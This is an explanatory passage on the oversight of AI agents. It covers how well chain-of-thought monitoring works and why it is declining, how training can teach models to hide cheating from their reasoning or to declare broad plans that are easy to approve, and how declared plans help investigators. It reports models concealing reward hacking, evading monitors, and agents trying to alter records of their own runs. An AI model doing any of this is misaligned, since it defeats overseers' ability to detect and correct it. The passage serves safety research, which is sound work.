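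Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to do this, even when they knew they were being monitored. AISI's newer results show that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when researchers ask them to, but still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words of reasoning. AISI didn't measure how often models do this without being asked.

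OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines what affects a model's ability to work without written reasoning and its ability to control that reasoning. Models could do more without written reasoning if they had a lower *perplexity*, meaning that they predicted text better after their initial training, or if their architecture was changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

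This makes the decline hard to avoid, because lower perplexity is one of developers' main goals. The blogger draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and calls on all the leading laboratories to publish their figures.

Checking whether an agent keeps to its plan works especially badly against harm that stays within the plan. If every action conforms, the agent's reasoning may be the only clue the monitor has. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

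AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. In its tests, recent models also evaded action-only monitors more often than earlier models did, so overseers can't simply go back to watching actions.

### What training does to declarations

A developer who wants agents to follow their plans might reward them for doing so. Suppose an agent exceeds its declared limits in 10% of jobs when they are narrow and in 1% when they are broad. It can earn nearly the full reward by declaring broad limits and otherwise working exactly as before, instead of taking more care to stay within narrow ones, as the developer hoped. Changing a few lines of the plan is probably easier to learn than changing conduct over thousands of actions.

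Rewarding agents for getting their plans approved could also teach them to leave out risks. A manager is more likely to question a plan that lists the risk of corrupting some addresses than one that omits it. Over many rounds of training, agents might come to write plans that are easier to approve without changing how they do the work.

These are predictions, and the nearest evidence comes from training on written reasoning. In an early 2025 experiment, OpenAI lowered a model's reward whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in the model's reasoning. The model cheated somewhat less, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating.

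Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives newer figures from a small training run, not used for any released model, in which the reward put pressure on the visible reasoning. During training, signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning. The share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track the actual amount of cheating, 100 cases at the start became 126, and the cases the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

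Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had done so while training several released models, and found no clear damage. Redwood Research judged in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Anthropic has made the mistake more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

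A model's reasoning can also stop matching its actions for less obvious reasons. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of AISI, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat despite an instruction not to. The reasoning stopped matching what the model did in the run with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but continued to match in the run without it. One pair of runs is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer could cause this mismatch without trying to control the content of the reasoning.

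Training can push in the other direction too. Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. They take several attempts at the same task and calculate, for each output:

reward = log(probability of the output after its own reasoning / average probability of the output after the reasoning from each attempt)

(The full version also divides by the output's length.) Suppose the model makes four attempts, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reasoning would carry no information about it and the reward would be zero. A further constraint limits how much the model may change which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, making it harder to invent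 a private code.

They tried this on a small model that had learned to hide its cheating on programming tasks:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the model cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Honest attempts that the monitor flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85 attempts in 100 to about 17. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests three other training methods, which also generally improved monitoring, by varying amounts. Developers can therefore partly counteract the decline, but repairs to small models may not keep up with the trend in the largest ones.

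A sensible precaution for declared plans would be to train agents to follow plans that somebody else wrote, because an agent can't earn reward by widening those. Developers can't simply leave conformance out of training, since the agents Oota and colleagues tested usually kept to fewer than half of their own plans. Developers should also keep managers' approvals out of the reward and track whether envelopes grow from one model to the next.

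This may not be enough, because models increasingly take account of how people assess them. OpenAI found that its models came to reason more about feedback and oversight, even when the task didn't mention either, and calls this *metagaming*. A model that reasons about how people judge plans is better able to write one they will like, although metagaming isn't harmful in itself.

### What the check still gains

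An uncooperative agent's declared plan is useful mainly as a commitment that people can compare with later evidence. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. A plan can help investigators even when the monitor had nothing to flag.

Without a plan, an agent can fit its explanation to whatever investigators have found. If they ask why customer records went to an outside address, it can call the transfer a backup. Declaring a plan makes the agent give its account before it knows what evidence will turn up. If it declared a backup that would be deleted after a week, investigators can check whether anyone ever tested or deleted it. If it declared no transfer at all, the transfer is a clear deviation from the plan.

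Lying about its plans becomes riskier for an agent the more harmful jobs it does. Suppose each harmful job has a 5% chance of producing evidence that contradicts the declared plan. If the jobs are independent, the chance of at least one contradiction over 50 jobs is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. One contradiction could lead the company to re-examine every job by the same model. This helps only if somebody looks for contradictions, and it doesn't help if the first job does irreparable damage.

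The agent must also be unable to alter its declared plan. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter records of their own runs, although they were open about it in their reasoning.

Declared plans also leave fewer actions unexplained. Suppose software can match 8,500 of the database agent's 8,640 actions to a declared step. The manager, or a second model, can then examine the other 140 closely. An agent attempting harm must either leave the harmful action among those 140 or present it as part of a declared step. If it presents the action as part of a step, software can compare the action with how other agents carried out the same step. A copying step that contacts an outside server is suspicious if the previous thirty copying steps didn't.

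An agent may also need longer reasoning to fit harm into an approved plan than to cause it directly. That would help monitors, because AISI found monitoring more useful when misbehaviour requires long reasoning. But this advantage will shrink as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

Finally, a plan makes it easier to assign responsibility. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. In the case of the closed accounts, the declaration wouldn't have prevented the loss, but it would show that the agent promised all customer records, the manager approved this wording, and nobody had checked the total against the finance department's figure. The company could then correct its procedure before the next migration.
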